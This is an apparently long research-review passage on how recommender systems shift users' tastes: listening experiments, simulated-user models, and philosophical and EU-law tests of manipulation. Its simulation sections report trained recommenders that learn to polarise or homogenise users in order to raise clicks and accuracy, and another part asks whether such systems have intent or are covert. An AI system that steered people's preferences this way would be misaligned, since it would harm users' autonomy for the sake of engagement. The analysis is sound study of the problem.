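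Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, did include such a follow-up. They recruited 110 people in Italy, Spain and Portugal who weren't keen listeners to electronic music. For the first four weeks, they only recorded what participants listened to. Over the next four, participants heard 20 three-minute mixes of electronic music. One group heard a different genre each time, while the other heard only trance, a fast and danceable style. For the last four weeks, they received no recommendations.

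After each mix, participants could explore the full tracks on YouTube. The researchers avoided Spotify, where participants usually listened, because its recommender might have learned from the extra plays, much as the recommender did in the sleep-reminder experiment.

Participants rated their openness to electronic music from 0 (unwilling to hear an hour of it even once a month) to 5 (willing to hear an hour every day). According to the 2024 version of *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, openness rose slightly by the end of the recommendations (*p* = 0.10), but a month later the difference from the start wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.16). The variety of the music made no detectable difference. The 2022 abstract therefore overstates the evidence on openness when it suggests that recommendations may have long-term effects on attitudes. Because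 both groups heard electronic music, even the initial rise could come from something else, such as answering the same questions six times.

One change in belief lasted longer. At the start, 79% of the people who went on to hear varied genres disagreed that electronic music mostly has acoustic instruments. After the recommendations, and again a month later, only about half disagreed. The trance group's answers stayed fairly stable. This randomised comparison shows that listeners learned a fact about the music, but gives much weaker evidence that they came to like it more.

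The order in which people hear new music may matter more than the amount. In *Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences*, Nonnemaker, Isufaj and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose an unfamiliar genre and listen to 120 songs in six steps. One group heard the new genre from the beginning. Two others started near their existing tastes and moved gradually towards the new genre, one with adjustments based on their likes and dislikes and one without.

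By the end, people in the gradual groups rated their affinity for the genre at 4.87 out of 7, compared with 1.94 in the group that heard it from the beginning. They liked 34% of the songs from the genre, compared with 12% in the other group. The group that heard the genre from the beginning reported more affinity at first, but this soon fell. If repetition alone increased liking, that group should have liked the genre most by the end, because it heard the most of it.

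However, only 21 people finished the experiment, including six in the group that heard the genre from the beginning, and some participants worked for the music video company involved. Participants could probably also tell that the system was meant to broaden their tastes, which may have influenced their ratings. The difference is large enough to be worth testing again, but the experiment took at most two weeks and Nonnemaker and colleagues report no later follow-up, so it doesn't show whether anyone acquired a lasting taste.

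### A design for the jazz listener

A music service that wanted to know whether its recommender gives people a taste for jazz could combine the best features of these experiments. It would need to do five things:

1. **Recruit new users.** They should join the experiment before the recommender has learned anything about them. Most will have used other recommenders, so researchers should ask which ones and for how long. They can then check whether the effect is larger among people with less experience.

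2. **Survey tastes before the first slate.** Researchers can play everyone the same jazz and non-jazz tracks, without showing predicted ratings, and ask how much they enjoy each one. This also makes the experiment cheaper. Suppose liking for jazz has a standard deviation of 25 on a 100-point scale. An 80% chance of detecting a two-point effect at the usual 5% significance level requires about 2,450 people in each group. If the first survey correlates at 0.7 with the last, adjusting for it cuts this to about 1,250. With 47 people in each group, roughly the number that Porcaro and colleagues analysed, the smallest effect that researchers could reliably detect would be about ten points.

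3. **Assign feeds at random and keep them for months.** One group gets the recommender and another gets tracks drawn evenly from the whole catalogue. People with random feeds will probably listen less, as they did on TipTop, so a difference in taste could come from the amount of music and not the selection. A third group could use the recommender with a limit on listening time that matches the random group's average.

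4. **Measure tastes off the platform.** Researchers should repeat the listening test on a separate website and pay everyone to take it, including people who have cancelled their subscriptions. They should also ask what people have been listening to elsewhere. Otherwise, they will lose track of the users who most disliked their assigned feed.

5. **Withdraw the recommender and follow up.** After the main test, researchers can move half of the recommender group to the random feed, making sure that no learned profile or list of followed artists carries over. Suppose that three months later liking for jazz averages 40 among people who kept the recommender, 25 among those who always had the random feed, and 35 among those who switched. Ten of the 15 points have then outlasted the recommender. If the last group had fallen back to 25, the recommender would have been sustaining their interest in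 jazz without giving them a lasting taste for it.

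## Predicting the shift from logged data and simulated users

The experiment just outlined would take many months, and it could detect a shift in people's tastes only after the recommender had caused it. *Simulations in Recommender Systems* (2021), which describes industry practice, notes that a company can run only a few such experiments at once and that each may be expensive. If a company could predict a shift from records it already holds, it could drop the worst designs before anyone used them.

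Predictions are also useful for training. A recommender that learns by trial and error tries many bad policies, and Carroll and colleagues point out that training it on real users would be costly and risky. They propose using old logs to build a model of how users change, then running new recommenders on that model.

### From old logs to predicted tastes

In the loop that Carroll and colleagues describe, the user's hidden internal state includes not only preferences but anything else that affects later behaviour, such as what the user expects the feed to show. If researchers knew the rules by which this state changes, they could calculate how likely each future state was. In practice they don't know them, so the method approximates the calculation in four steps:

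1. A neural network takes a user's past slates and choices and produces a belief about the user's preferences at the next step, meaning a probability for each possible set of preferences.
2. An assumed choice model, the conditional logit described earlier, turns that belief and the next slate into a probability for each item.
3. Researchers compare these probabilities with what the user actually chose, and adjust the network until it gives the actual choices a high probability. They never need a direct measure of preferences.
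4. To predict the effect of a new policy, researchers let it pick a slate, draw a choice at random from the predicted probabilities, add both to the history, and repeat. Averaging many such runs gives the predicted preferences at each later date.

Suppose the network assigns a 50% probability that a listener is a jazz lover, who would pick jazz from a certain slate 90% of the time, and a 50% probability that they are a pop lover, who would pick it 10% of the time. The predicted probability of jazz is then 50%. If the listener picks jazz, the probability that they are a jazz lover rises to 90%. The prediction for the same slate becomes 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10%, or 82%, as long as their taste hasn't changed since.

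A network that assigned all its probability to the listener liking both styles equally would also have predicted 50% at the start. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that several beliefs about preferences can imply the same choices, in which case we can't identify the right one from any log. They restrict the network to beliefs made up of a few bell-shaped curves. This was enough in their tests, but real tastes may not have that shape.

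The method also treats anything that affects a user's choice from a given slate as a preference. If the jazz listener has learned which records are good, or has discovered that they liked jazz all along, the network's output will show a shift in preferences. Carroll and colleagues accept that their "preferences" are only whatever drives behaviour at a given moment. Their method can correct for changing slates, but separate tests are still needed to distinguish a change in taste from new information or the discovery of an existing taste.

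A variation on the method uses a person's later choices to estimate their preferences before they started using the recommender, then simulates their whole history again under a different recommender. This would help with people a recommender has already influenced, such as long-time users of X's algorithm.

### The test on simulated users

Researchers can't observe a real person's true preferences to check an estimate, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. Each user's taste and each item is a point on a circle. The value of an item to a user is the cosine of the angle between the two points, which is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are a quarter of the circle apart and −1 if they are opposite. Users' tastes start near 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°.

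Carroll and colleagues gave the simulated users two traits that affect the results. First, the users' tastes drift towards whatever they expect to see. This rule comes from an economic theory in which people choose their own preferences and favour those that will be easy to satisfy. Second, the users read too much into the latest slate. If it contains twice as much of one kind of item as of another, they expect a ratio of eight to one in future.

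The other trait is that some tastes make users more consistent. The choice model's consistency parameter, β, has a small peak of 1 at 80° and a large peak of 4 at 270°. Under the logit formula, a user at 80° who chooses from a slate with equal amounts of everything picks items worth 0.45 on average, while a user at 270° picks items worth 0.86. Moving a user from 80° to 270° therefore nearly doubles engagement, which is a small-scale example of Russell's argument.

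They then generated 10,000 histories of ten steps each and used 7,500 of them for training. In half of the histories, each slate concentrated on a randomly chosen part of the circle. In the other half, users saw an even mix of everything 80% of the time.

The network predicted preferences on histories it had not seen about as well as an exact calculation that used the true rules for how preferences change. Carroll and colleagues then predicted how 1,000 users would change with a random feed, their stand-in for natural shifts. The predicted pattern looked much like the true one, in which tastes stay fairly spread out but drift towards 80°. They show the match in a pair of plots but give no number for how close it is.

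This test was fairly easy because the random feed shows an even mix of everything, and half of the training histories consisted mostly of that mix. The test also used averages across users. The network did somewhat worse when Carroll and colleagues used it to predict how particular users would have changed with a random feed.

Carroll and colleagues also helped the network by giving it the true value of β at every point on the circle. Its predictions were still good when these values were moderately wrong, but worsened as the error grew. They suggest that a company could detect a bad choice model because it would predict choices less well. That check would catch some errors, but not the confusion between strong and consistent preferences described earlier. The simulation avoids this problem because all its users have equally strong preferences, which isn't true of real listeners.

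### A recommender that looked safer than it was

Carroll and colleagues also trained a recommender by reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over all ten steps. It drove users to a small region of the circle, away from where the random feed would have taken them. The researchers totalled the value of the items users chose, first under users' current tastes and then under the tastes they would have had with the random feed. The difference between the two totals is the induced shift *D* defined earlier.

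The table compares the true totals with the learned model's estimates. It also includes a recommender that Carroll and colleagues penalised during training for inducing preference shifts. The induced shift is calculated from the other two columns.

| Recommender | | Value under current tastes | Value under random-feed tastes | Induced shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | True | 7.49 | −1.09 | 8.58 |
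| | Estimated | 5.58 | +2.05 | 3.53 |
| Penalised | True | 5.28 | 4.57 | 0.71 |
| | Estimated | 5.42 | 3.88 | 1.54 |

With the tastes a random feed would have given them, users would on balance have disliked what they chose (a true value of −1.09), but the model estimated that they would have mildly liked it (+2.05). The model also underestimated the value under current tastes, so it missed more than half of the induced shift. For the penalised recommender, it estimated about twice the true shift. The unpenalised recommender actually shifted users twelve times as much as the penalised one, but the model estimated little more than twice as much.

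Carroll and colleagues trained two penalised and two unpenalised recommenders, one of each kind on the true users and one on the model's simulated users. They stress that the model still ranked the policies correctly. It did rank the penalised recommenders above the unpenalised ones, but it reversed the order of the two penalised recommenders. Their true totals are 16.05 and 15.52, and the model's estimates are 14.87 and 15.15, on a score that adds the value under current, initial and random-feed tastes.

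A company could therefore use the ranking to choose between two very different designs, but a regulator could not rely on the estimate to decide whether a single design was acceptable. For example, if the rule were that people must not end up with things they would reject given the tastes they would have under a random feed, the unpenalised recommender would wrongly pass.

The most likely reason for the error is that the old policies picked slates at random, so few users in the logs had seen ten slates in a row that all pushed the same way. The network had to extrapolate to users under steady pressure, and it underestimated their response. Most companies' logs have a similar gap, since they contain little data on recommenders that differ from those the company has already used. The estimates are therefore least reliable for new kinds of recommender, which most need checking.

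### Which assumption makes manipulation pay

In earlier simulations, researchers wrote their own rules for how users change instead of learning them from logs, then observed how a learning algorithm behaved under those rules. *T-RECS* (2021), a software tool for such studies, shifts the user's tastes towards the chosen item after each choice. Researchers can learn something about the algorithm from the results, but the results depend heavily on the rules.

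Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender puts one article at the top and predicts what the user will click. In the simulation, seeing an article always increases a user's interest in its topic and reduces their interest in other topics. Users also come back more often if the top article interests them.

Krueger and colleagues compared ordinary training with population-based training, which runs 20 recommenders and, after every ten steps, replaces the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate. A recommender whose earlier articles happened to make its users more predictable will score better, so the training will copy it even though no recommender plans ahead. Population-based training produced accurate recommenders sooner, and users' interests also changed faster and further. The audience typically shrank to a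 single type of user within a few hundred steps.

Manipulation improves accuracy here because the simulated users never tire of repetition. Each time a topic is shown, the next click on it becomes easier to predict. If interest peaked and then fell, as in Knight's model of streaming, a recommender that kept showing the same topic would eventually lose accuracy. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that some drift occurs "by construction" and say their finding is the difference between the two training methods. That difference depends on the audience changing faster than individual interests do, and the extra drift appeared only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time.

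*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* uses a different rule. A recommender offers a user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, their chance of clicking on left-wing posts goes up by some factor, to a maximum of 75%. Left-wing posts likewise raise a right-wing user's chance of clicking on right-wing posts. The researchers based this rule loosely on field studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation.

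The algorithm learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the posts finding out which side the user was on, the second quarter mostly showing posts from the other side, and the rest mostly showing posts the user now clicked on more often. It showed centrists, whom the rule doesn't affect, what they liked. This difference shows that the algorithm was exploiting the rule and wasn't just showing people posts they disliked by accident.

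How much this pays depends on the size of the factor. Take a user who clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones:

- Thirty left-wing posts yield 12 clicks on average.
- If each right-wing post raises the 40% by a tenth of its current value, seven of them are enough to reach the maximum. They yield 0.7 clicks and the remaining 23 posts yield about 17, for a total of 18.
- If each right-wing post raises it by only a fiftieth, even one such post costs more clicks than it gains, and the best policy is never to show any.

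Whether the algorithm would polarise people therefore depends on a number that researchers would have to measure in real users. The rule also leaves out the chance that annoyed users quit, which would make the strategy less attractive.

The researchers also tried a simple rule that picks sources at random for the first ten posts and then sticks with whichever got the most clicks. It did about as well as the learned strategy. They see this as further reason for worry because the algorithm kept learning to polarise users even though other policies did about as well. But about three of those ten random posts come from the opposing side, so the simple rule also polarises users a little. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well a recommender that polarised no one would do.

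### User models from psychology

One way to make the rules less arbitrary is to take them from experiments. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, do this for three effects that psychologists have studied:

- **Mere exposure:** each item *x* moves the user's preferences *u* a fixed fraction γ of the way towards it, so *u* becomes *u* + γ(*x* − *u*).
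- **Operant conditioning:** people return to what has rewarded them. An item that is better than the user's recent experience led them to expect moves their preferences towards it, and a disappointing one moves them away.
- **Hedonic adaptation:** people get used to things. Preferences move back towards a personal baseline *b*, whatever the feed shows, so *u* becomes *u* + γ(*b* − *u*).

Suppose a listener's liking for jazz starts at 0.1, a jazz track is at 1, and γ is 0.1. With mere exposure, ten jazz tracks raise the liking to 0.69. With hedonic adaptation alone and a baseline of 0.1, the liking stays at 0.1.

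Curmei and colleagues simulated a recommender that always shows the item with the highest predicted rating, and found that its effect on users depended on which psychological model the simulation used. With mere exposure, the user's taste settles on a single item that the recommender keeps repeating. With operant conditioning, liking grows until the user's expectations catch up. A small disappointment then starts a decline into boredom, which lasts until another item surprises the user and the cycle repeats. With hedonic adaptation, the recommender has no lasting effect.

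These predictions are specific enough to test on a working platform. When recommenders choose content partly at random, the mere-exposure model predicts that ratings will stay fairly steady even as the content changes, while the operant-conditioning model predicts that they will swing. Curmei and colleagues know of no psychological evidence for such swings and suggest that their conditioning formula may need revising. They did not compare any of the three models with data from real users.

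The cited experiments can't supply a value of γ for six months of streaming, because most were short. In one, people's ratings of a product's shape rose by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale with each viewing, but by only 0.03 when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. In another, people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into it.

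Curmei and colleagues criticise Carroll and colleagues for adopting the theory of chosen preferences without discussing whether it applies to people who use recommenders. The criticism is fair. It affects the pictures of recommenders driving users round the circle and the numbers in the table above, which all depend on the theory. It doesn't affect the estimation method, because the network learns from logs instead.

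Curmei and colleagues' models assume that users already have preferences about everything, including things they have never come across, so nobody in these simulations discovers anything. This matters for the jazz listener, because a researcher who fitted such a model to real logs would record every discovery as a change in preference.

Curmei and colleagues built a recommender that keeps pushing a user's tastes in the direction they have just moved. In simulations, it did worse than a standard recommender when users' tastes were fixed, but achieved both higher engagement and more variety when users followed the mere-exposure rule. A company that judged its recommenders by engagement and variety would therefore prefer the one designed to move people's tastes.

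### Users played by language models

Some researchers now have a language model play the user instead of writing rules. *SimUSER* (Bougie and Watanabe, 2025) gives each simulated user an age, occupation, personality and memory, all inferred or copied from a real person's viewing history. The language model then browses pages of recommendations, decides what to watch, rates it and chooses when to leave.

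In one test, the recommender offered 50 of these users only action and horror films. Bougie and Watanabe asked them to rate 500 randomly selected films after 5, 20 and 50 pages. Ratings rose for the genres the recommender favoured, especially after 20 pages, and tended to fall for very different genres. Bougie and Watanabe conclude that the system can reproduce the exposure effect, but they call for further validation.

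I would treat this as weak evidence about people. The test had no human participants and no reported comparison group of simulated users with a varied feed. The ratings could also rise without anything resembling a change in taste. The system stores a record of each film a simulated user watches and retrieves some of these records when it asks for new ratings. After 50 pages, the records are full of action and horror, which may be enough to raise the ratings. The language model's training data probably also included descriptions of the exposure effect, and the model may be reproducing it.

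Bougie and Watanabe do compare their system with real behaviour elsewhere. Across 55 online experiments with food recommendations, their simulated users were better than two rival systems at predicting how many pages people visited. That is useful to a company that wants to know which design will keep people browsing, but it doesn't show that the simulated users' tastes change the way people's do.

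There are specific reasons to doubt that simulated users behave like real ones. Designers usually intend one setting to control what a simulated user likes and another to control how long they browse. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) shows that the activity setting also alters preferences, and that average satisfaction scores hide the problem. Someone studying preference shifts with such users could mistake a more active user for one with different tastes. *SR-Agent* (2026) cites tests by Yoon and colleagues in which language models simulating users deviated systematically from human behaviour.

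### Checking predictions against real people

A simulation can show that an algorithm will exploit a weakness if users have it, and how strong the weakness must be before exploiting it increases the algorithm's reward. It can also compare two algorithms on identical users, which no experiment with people can do. Only data from people can show whether they have the weakness. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* would be much more informative about real platforms if researchers randomly varied how many posts from the opposing side people saw, and then measured how often they clicked on posts from their own side.

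The best check on a model that learns from logs is to test it on a recommender it wasn't trained on. Researchers could train the model on logs from several recommenders, use it to predict what a different one would do, and publish the prediction before a randomised experiment begins. TipTop's random feed would have suited this test well. But the experiment should also include a recommender that steers users hard, since the model of Carroll and colleagues did worst on that kind. Jazz would be a suitable subject, with volunteers who know that the feed may be designed to change their taste.

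Different beliefs about preferences can imply the same choices, so correctly predicting the volunteers' choices would not be enough. Researchers would also need to compare the predicted tastes with the results of a listening test away from the platform, like the one in the experiment outlined earlier.

Researchers should run the same experiments on simulated users as on people. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) examines whether a simulator matches people's causal responses as well as the overall distribution of their behaviour. For preference shifts, the causal responses are the relevant test. The electronic-music experiment found at most a slight rise in openness to the genre, so a language model would fail this test if its simulated listeners became devoted fans. Ideally, researchers would use an experiment whose results were published after the model was trained, so that the model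 could not simply repeat them.

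## Tests for whether a change was legitimate

Suppose researchers have shown that a recommender caused a shift in someone's tastes, and by how much. That still leaves open whether the person has grounds for complaint. Some of the proposed tests look at how the recommender influenced the person, and others at whether the person approves of the result. European law also requires harm. Four invented cases help to compare the tests:

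- The opera lover had never listened to opera until a music service began suggesting arias. A year later, they go to the opera every month.
- The late-night viewer watches short videos until 2 a.m. because each one starts automatically. They regret it every morning and have deleted the app twice.
- The partisan used to watch news from several political viewpoints. The recommender gradually moved their feed towards one party's commentators, because loyal viewers of those commentators spend more time on the app. The partisan thinks the feed simply follows their interests, and approves of their new outlook.
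- The teenager has tired of the pop music they loved at eleven. This would have happened by the summer anyway, but the recommender brought it forward to the spring by replacing the music as soon as their clicks fell.

### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence on a person's decisions. Persuasion openly gives people reasons or incentives, and coercion leaves them only one acceptable option. In both cases, people understand what is happening and can take it into account. Manipulation works because its targets don't understand what is happening, and it usually exploits a weakness in how they decide. Susser and colleagues worry more when the influence targets a particular person's weaknesses, but they consider only hiddenness strictly necessary for manipulation.

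Susser and colleagues give the example of someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. One group of friends openly parades martinis in front of this person. Another group wants the person to stay sober and leaves articles about the calories in alcohol where the person will see them, without revealing why. They argue that only the second group is manipulating the person, even though it brings about the better decision. They add that a hidden influence can be manipulative even if the person would have made the same decision without it. A researcher therefore can't establish that a recommender passes this test by showing that it induced no shift.

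Guilt trips are a standard counterexample to the view that manipulation must be covert, because people often know when someone is trying to make them feel guilty. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, accept covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warn that it can fail in such cases. Susser and colleagues reply that open influence is coercion if the person can't resist it, and that a person who could have resisted but didn't has simply acted on bad reasons.

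This reply has the awkward implication that autoplay may not manipulate the late-night viewer, who knows that the next video will start by itself. Susser and colleagues discuss a similar feature in Uber's app, which lines up a driver's next ride before the current one ends. They don't consider it obviously manipulative, because drivers may feel pressured but probably don't feel tricked. Under the philosopher Robert Noggle's rival theory, tempting people to want what they have no reason to want is manipulation, so the late-night viewer could have a complaint. Susser and colleagues might agree that the viewer was manipulated if the recommender had learned that this viewer can't stop after sentimental clips and saved those clips for midnight. They have a similar worry about messages timed to reach Uber drivers when their bills are due.

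The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that hiddenness is too hard to define. He asks whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues answer that people needn't know every detail, as long as their ordinary assumptions about the influence are correct. Smokers assume that health officials want to put them off smoking. If the alcohol industry had bribed the officials so that smokers would turn to drink, that assumption would be false and the influence would be hidden.

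Most users probably assume that a recommender suggests things they might like, which is true in the opera lover's case. The partisan assumes the same, but the recommender chose videos partly for their effect on what the partisan would watch later. Researchers could look for such mistakes by asking users why they think they see certain items and comparing the answers with what the company trains the system to do. However, Susser and colleagues hold that someone must intend the influence to be hidden, and perhaps nobody at the company knew what the recommender had learned.

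### Whether a ranking algorithm can have intent or be covert

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* addresses this difficulty by considering manipulation that no designer intended. It describes four marks of manipulation: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Russell's argument is about incentives. A system may have an incentive to manipulate without acting on it, and a system with random settings could behave manipulatively by chance.

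Intent separates such accidents from systematic behaviour. It doesn't require consciousness, only that we can understand the system as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. Under a more detailed definition by Henry Ashton, a co-author of the paper, a system intends a result if:

1. it could have acted differently;
2. it can observe whether the result occurs;
3. it foresees that its action will cause the result; and
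4. the result benefits it.

A recommender that ranks videos only by the chance of an immediate click fails the third condition, because it doesn't predict what the user will want later. One trained for long-term watch time might meet it. The second condition is a problem for both, since recommenders observe clicks, not preferences. A recommender could therefore intend the partisan to watch more next month, but it probably could not intend to change the partisan's tastes, even if that is how it gets the extra viewing.

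Checking what a system predicts usually requires access to its model of the world, and many reinforcement learning systems have no separate model to inspect. Researchers can instead check whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. By this test, the algorithm in the user-tampering simulation behaved as if it had intent, because it steered only the users whose clicks it could increase. A company could retrain its recommender on simulated users whose tastes never change and see whether the recommender still chose the same sequences of videos.

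It may be easier to look for intent in the company. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that someone can manipulate without being aware of any intent to manipulate, as long as they intend to achieve some aim and are reckless about how they do it. This would describe a company that trains its recommender to increase watch time, knows that this may change people's politics and doesn't check whether it does.

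A ranking algorithm can be covert without anyone hiding anything. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* defines covertness as the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Few users know how their feeds work, and even the engineers may not understand what a system has learned, so almost every recommender is covert to some degree. The opera lover knows no more about the algorithm than the partisan does, so their ignorance can't explain why only one of them might have a complaint. A narrower test, whether the user has a false assumption about the system's purpose, does distinguish them.

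The paper treats an influence that people know about as persuasion if they accept it and as coercion if they don't. Autoplay would therefore be coercive for the late-night viewer, who knows about it but doesn't accept it. That seems too strong for a feature the viewer can switch off or escape by closing the app.

The last mark is harm. On one definition, an action harms a person if they would have been better off on balance without it. Applying this definition requires a baseline and a judgement about what is good for the person. The judgement is easy for the late-night viewer, who loses sleep, but people with different politics will disagree about whether the partisan is worse off. Some researchers avoid the problem by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, but that would include software that chooses maths exercises to help students learn.

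### Approval before and after the change

Asking users avoids some of these judgements. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* suggests that Meta could ask users how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month and let its recommender take the answers into account. Researchers could also ask people after a change whether they approve of it.

Approval in advance is a good test for the late-night viewer, who would say at noon that they want to be asleep by 11 p.m., but a bad one for the teenager, who at age eleven might have been horrified to learn that they would one day find their favourite songs childish. If every legitimate change needed the earlier self's approval, nobody could legitimately help people outgrow preferences they once wanted to keep.

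A better test is to ask people in advance which kinds of influence they accept. The opera lover might have had no interest in opera but been happy for the service to suggest unfamiliar music. The partisan might have refused to let a service narrow their news to keep them watching. However, people can only judge methods that someone has thought of, and a recommender may learn others. Some requests may also be wrong to follow, and platforms have a conflict of interest when users ask for less influence.

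A different weakness of later approval is that the influence may have produced the approval too. Suppose the partisan has a twin with the same initial outlook, and the recommender steers one twin to the left and the other to the right. A year later, both approve of their new views. If later approval were enough to make a change legitimate, the company could defend steering either twin in either direction equally well.

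*Sour Grapes* (Elster, 1983) discusses a more general version of this problem. In the fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and declares them sour. Suppose the fox really stops wanting them. It has what Elster calls an adaptive preference, a desire that has adapted to what is available. If all that matters is satisfying desires, the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes.

Elster has two objections to this conclusion. If desires could adapt to anything, every policy would satisfy them, so the aim of satisfying desires would give no guidance. Also, it seems clear that the fox would have been better off with the grapes. A recommender can cause a similar adaptation by changing what is available. If it stops showing the partisan any opposing commentators, the partisan may stop wanting to hear from them.

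But we can't dismiss later approval just because an influence helped produce it. The opera lover approves of their new taste because they have heard a lot of opera, and music teachers hope for this kind of approval. Elster contrasts the fox, whose desires change through a blind process, with a Stoic or Buddhist who deliberately tries to want only what the world provides. The opera lover fits neither description. They didn't plan to love opera but came to love it by finding out what it is like, whereas the fox's desires changed for reasons that had nothing to do with how the grapes taste.

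Users' later disapproval of a change is better evidence about its legitimacy than their later approval. If a viewer regrets a late-night viewing habit that the recommender encouraged, the recommender's influence is unlikely to explain the regret.

### Approval on learning how the desire arose

In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman asks what people would think of a desire or trait if they knew how they had come to have it. If some part of that history would make them disavow the desire or trait, they aren't autonomous with respect to it. Christman gives the example of a revolutionary who is devoted to her cause only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her, which she no longer remembers. The test concerns her attitude to the devotion in light of its history, not her attitude to the history alone, because people can think that their upbringing was too strict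 and still accept how they turned out.

Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes Christman's original version of the test, from 1991. It has three conditions for autonomy with respect to a desire:

1. The person didn't resist the development of the desire while attending to it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had attended to it.
2. Factors that inhibit self-reflection didn't influence this lack of resistance.
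3. The person's reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

By 2009, Christman had replaced resistance with alienation. Under the new test, quoted in Quante's *Autonomous by default* (2012), the person must be able to act on the trait and reflect on it critically. If they reflected on its history at length, in a variety of conditions and without distortion, they must not conclude that the trait has no acceptable place in their life story. This version concerns people's basic values and commitments, so it suits the partisan's outlook better than a taste for opera.

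Researchers could try the test on volunteers like the partisan. A random half would get a dated history of their feed, showing how its political content changed and what the recommender gained from each change. The other half would get an equally long account of something harmless, such as how the app compresses video. A few weeks later, both groups would answer questions about their political views away from the app. If 30% of the first group disowned their new outlook, compared with 10% of the second, learning the history would have raised the share who disowned it by 20 percentage points.

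The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes a common objection to tests based on reflection, which is that manipulation may distort people's judgements about their desires as much as the desires themselves. After a year of one party's commentators, the partisan may judge the history of their feed by those commentators' standards. Asking whether the partisan approves of that judgement raises the same problem, as does every further question about whether they approve.

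Christman responds by excluding reflection under distorting influences, such as drugs, intimidation and an education that severely limits people's opportunities to ask questions. It is unclear whether a one-sided feed belongs on this list. It is much milder than torture, and if it counts, a one-sided newspaper or family might count too. Researchers could give the volunteers a mixed feed for a few weeks before asking for their views, but this would only reduce the problem.

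Quante objects that "alienation" is ambiguous. It could mean anything short of wholehearted approval, or a deep rejection of part of oneself. If it means deep rejection, as Christman's argument seems to require, the test is too weak, because someone who was only a little ashamed of watching videos until 2 a.m. would pass. Christman sets a low bar because everyone has some inner conflict, and few people would count as autonomous if they had to approve wholeheartedly of all their traits.

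Reflection can also damage what people reflect on. Christman describes someone who tells their partner at breakfast that they have been reconsidering their commitment. This may shake the relationship even if they have decided to stay. The opera lover might enjoy opera less for a while after learning that the service suggested their first aria to meet an engagement target. Waiting between telling people the history and asking what they think of it would help separate a passing reaction from a lasting one.

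### Desires about desires

Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order and second-order desires. A smoker may want a cigarette but wish they didn't. The wish is a second-order desire because it is about what to want. On this test, people have grounds for complaint if a recommender leads them to act on desires they don't want to have.

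Brown argues that today's recommenders do this by design, because they learn mostly from behaviour. Watch time is a poor guide to why someone watched a video, and a worse one to whether they wish they hadn't wanted to watch it.

Some of Brown's evidence comes from an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in which people could set limits on their phone use that were hard to override. Without being paid to, 78% of participants set limits that constrained their use and kept them in place through the final weeks. Average screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Many people therefore seem to want help using their phones less, as the late-night viewer does. But the limits covered how long people used their phones, so the experiment doesn't show whether they wanted different tastes.

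The partisan passes the test because they want to care about politics the way they now do. But if the recommender produced this second-order desire along with the first-order one, the test has the same weakness as later approval. Asking about the partisan's earlier second-order desires might help, but the opera lover probably had no second-order desires about opera before hearing any.

Brown adds self-understanding as another element, to deal with discovery. The BBC journalist Ellie House came to realise that she was bisexual after Netflix increasingly recommended series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a "sapphic" playlist. She would probably not have asked for these recommendations if she had controlled everything in her feeds. A recommender that only served people's existing second-order desires could therefore prevent valuable changes.

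Recommendations can also mislead people about themselves. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who sees many posts aimed at conservative Muslim women and concludes that she behaves like a conservative, so she limits contact with her conservative relatives. But the recommender was mainly responding to her neighbourhood. Brown proposes that recommenders explain which similarities between users they rely on. For example, a service could tell people that they often engage with posts popular in a certain community and ask whether they want more.

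### The test in European law

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation by AI systems. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. For a recommender to fall under it:

1. The recommender must use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The objective or effect must be to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
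3. This must cause them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The result must be significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

The European Commission adopted guidelines on the ban in February 2025. Under them, a system is prohibited only if it meets all of the ban's conditions, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Another law firm, Freshfields, notes that the guidelines aren't binding and call for a case-by-case assessment. The EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what the ban means.

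Under the AI Act, a system that distorts behaviour can be prohibited even if the company didn't aim to distort it. But unless the technique is subliminal, it must be "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive, and it is unclear whose purpose counts. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) considers inferring intent from the designers, the product, the user or the system's foreseeable effects. Relying on foreseeable effects would make the test more like negligence. It would cover a company that ignored signs of what its recommender had learned, but it would also stretch the ordinary meaning of "purposefully".

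The third condition requires a baseline, because what people would otherwise have decided depends on which feed they would have seen instead. The condition also fits a single purchase or vote better than a gradual change in taste, which affects many small choices.

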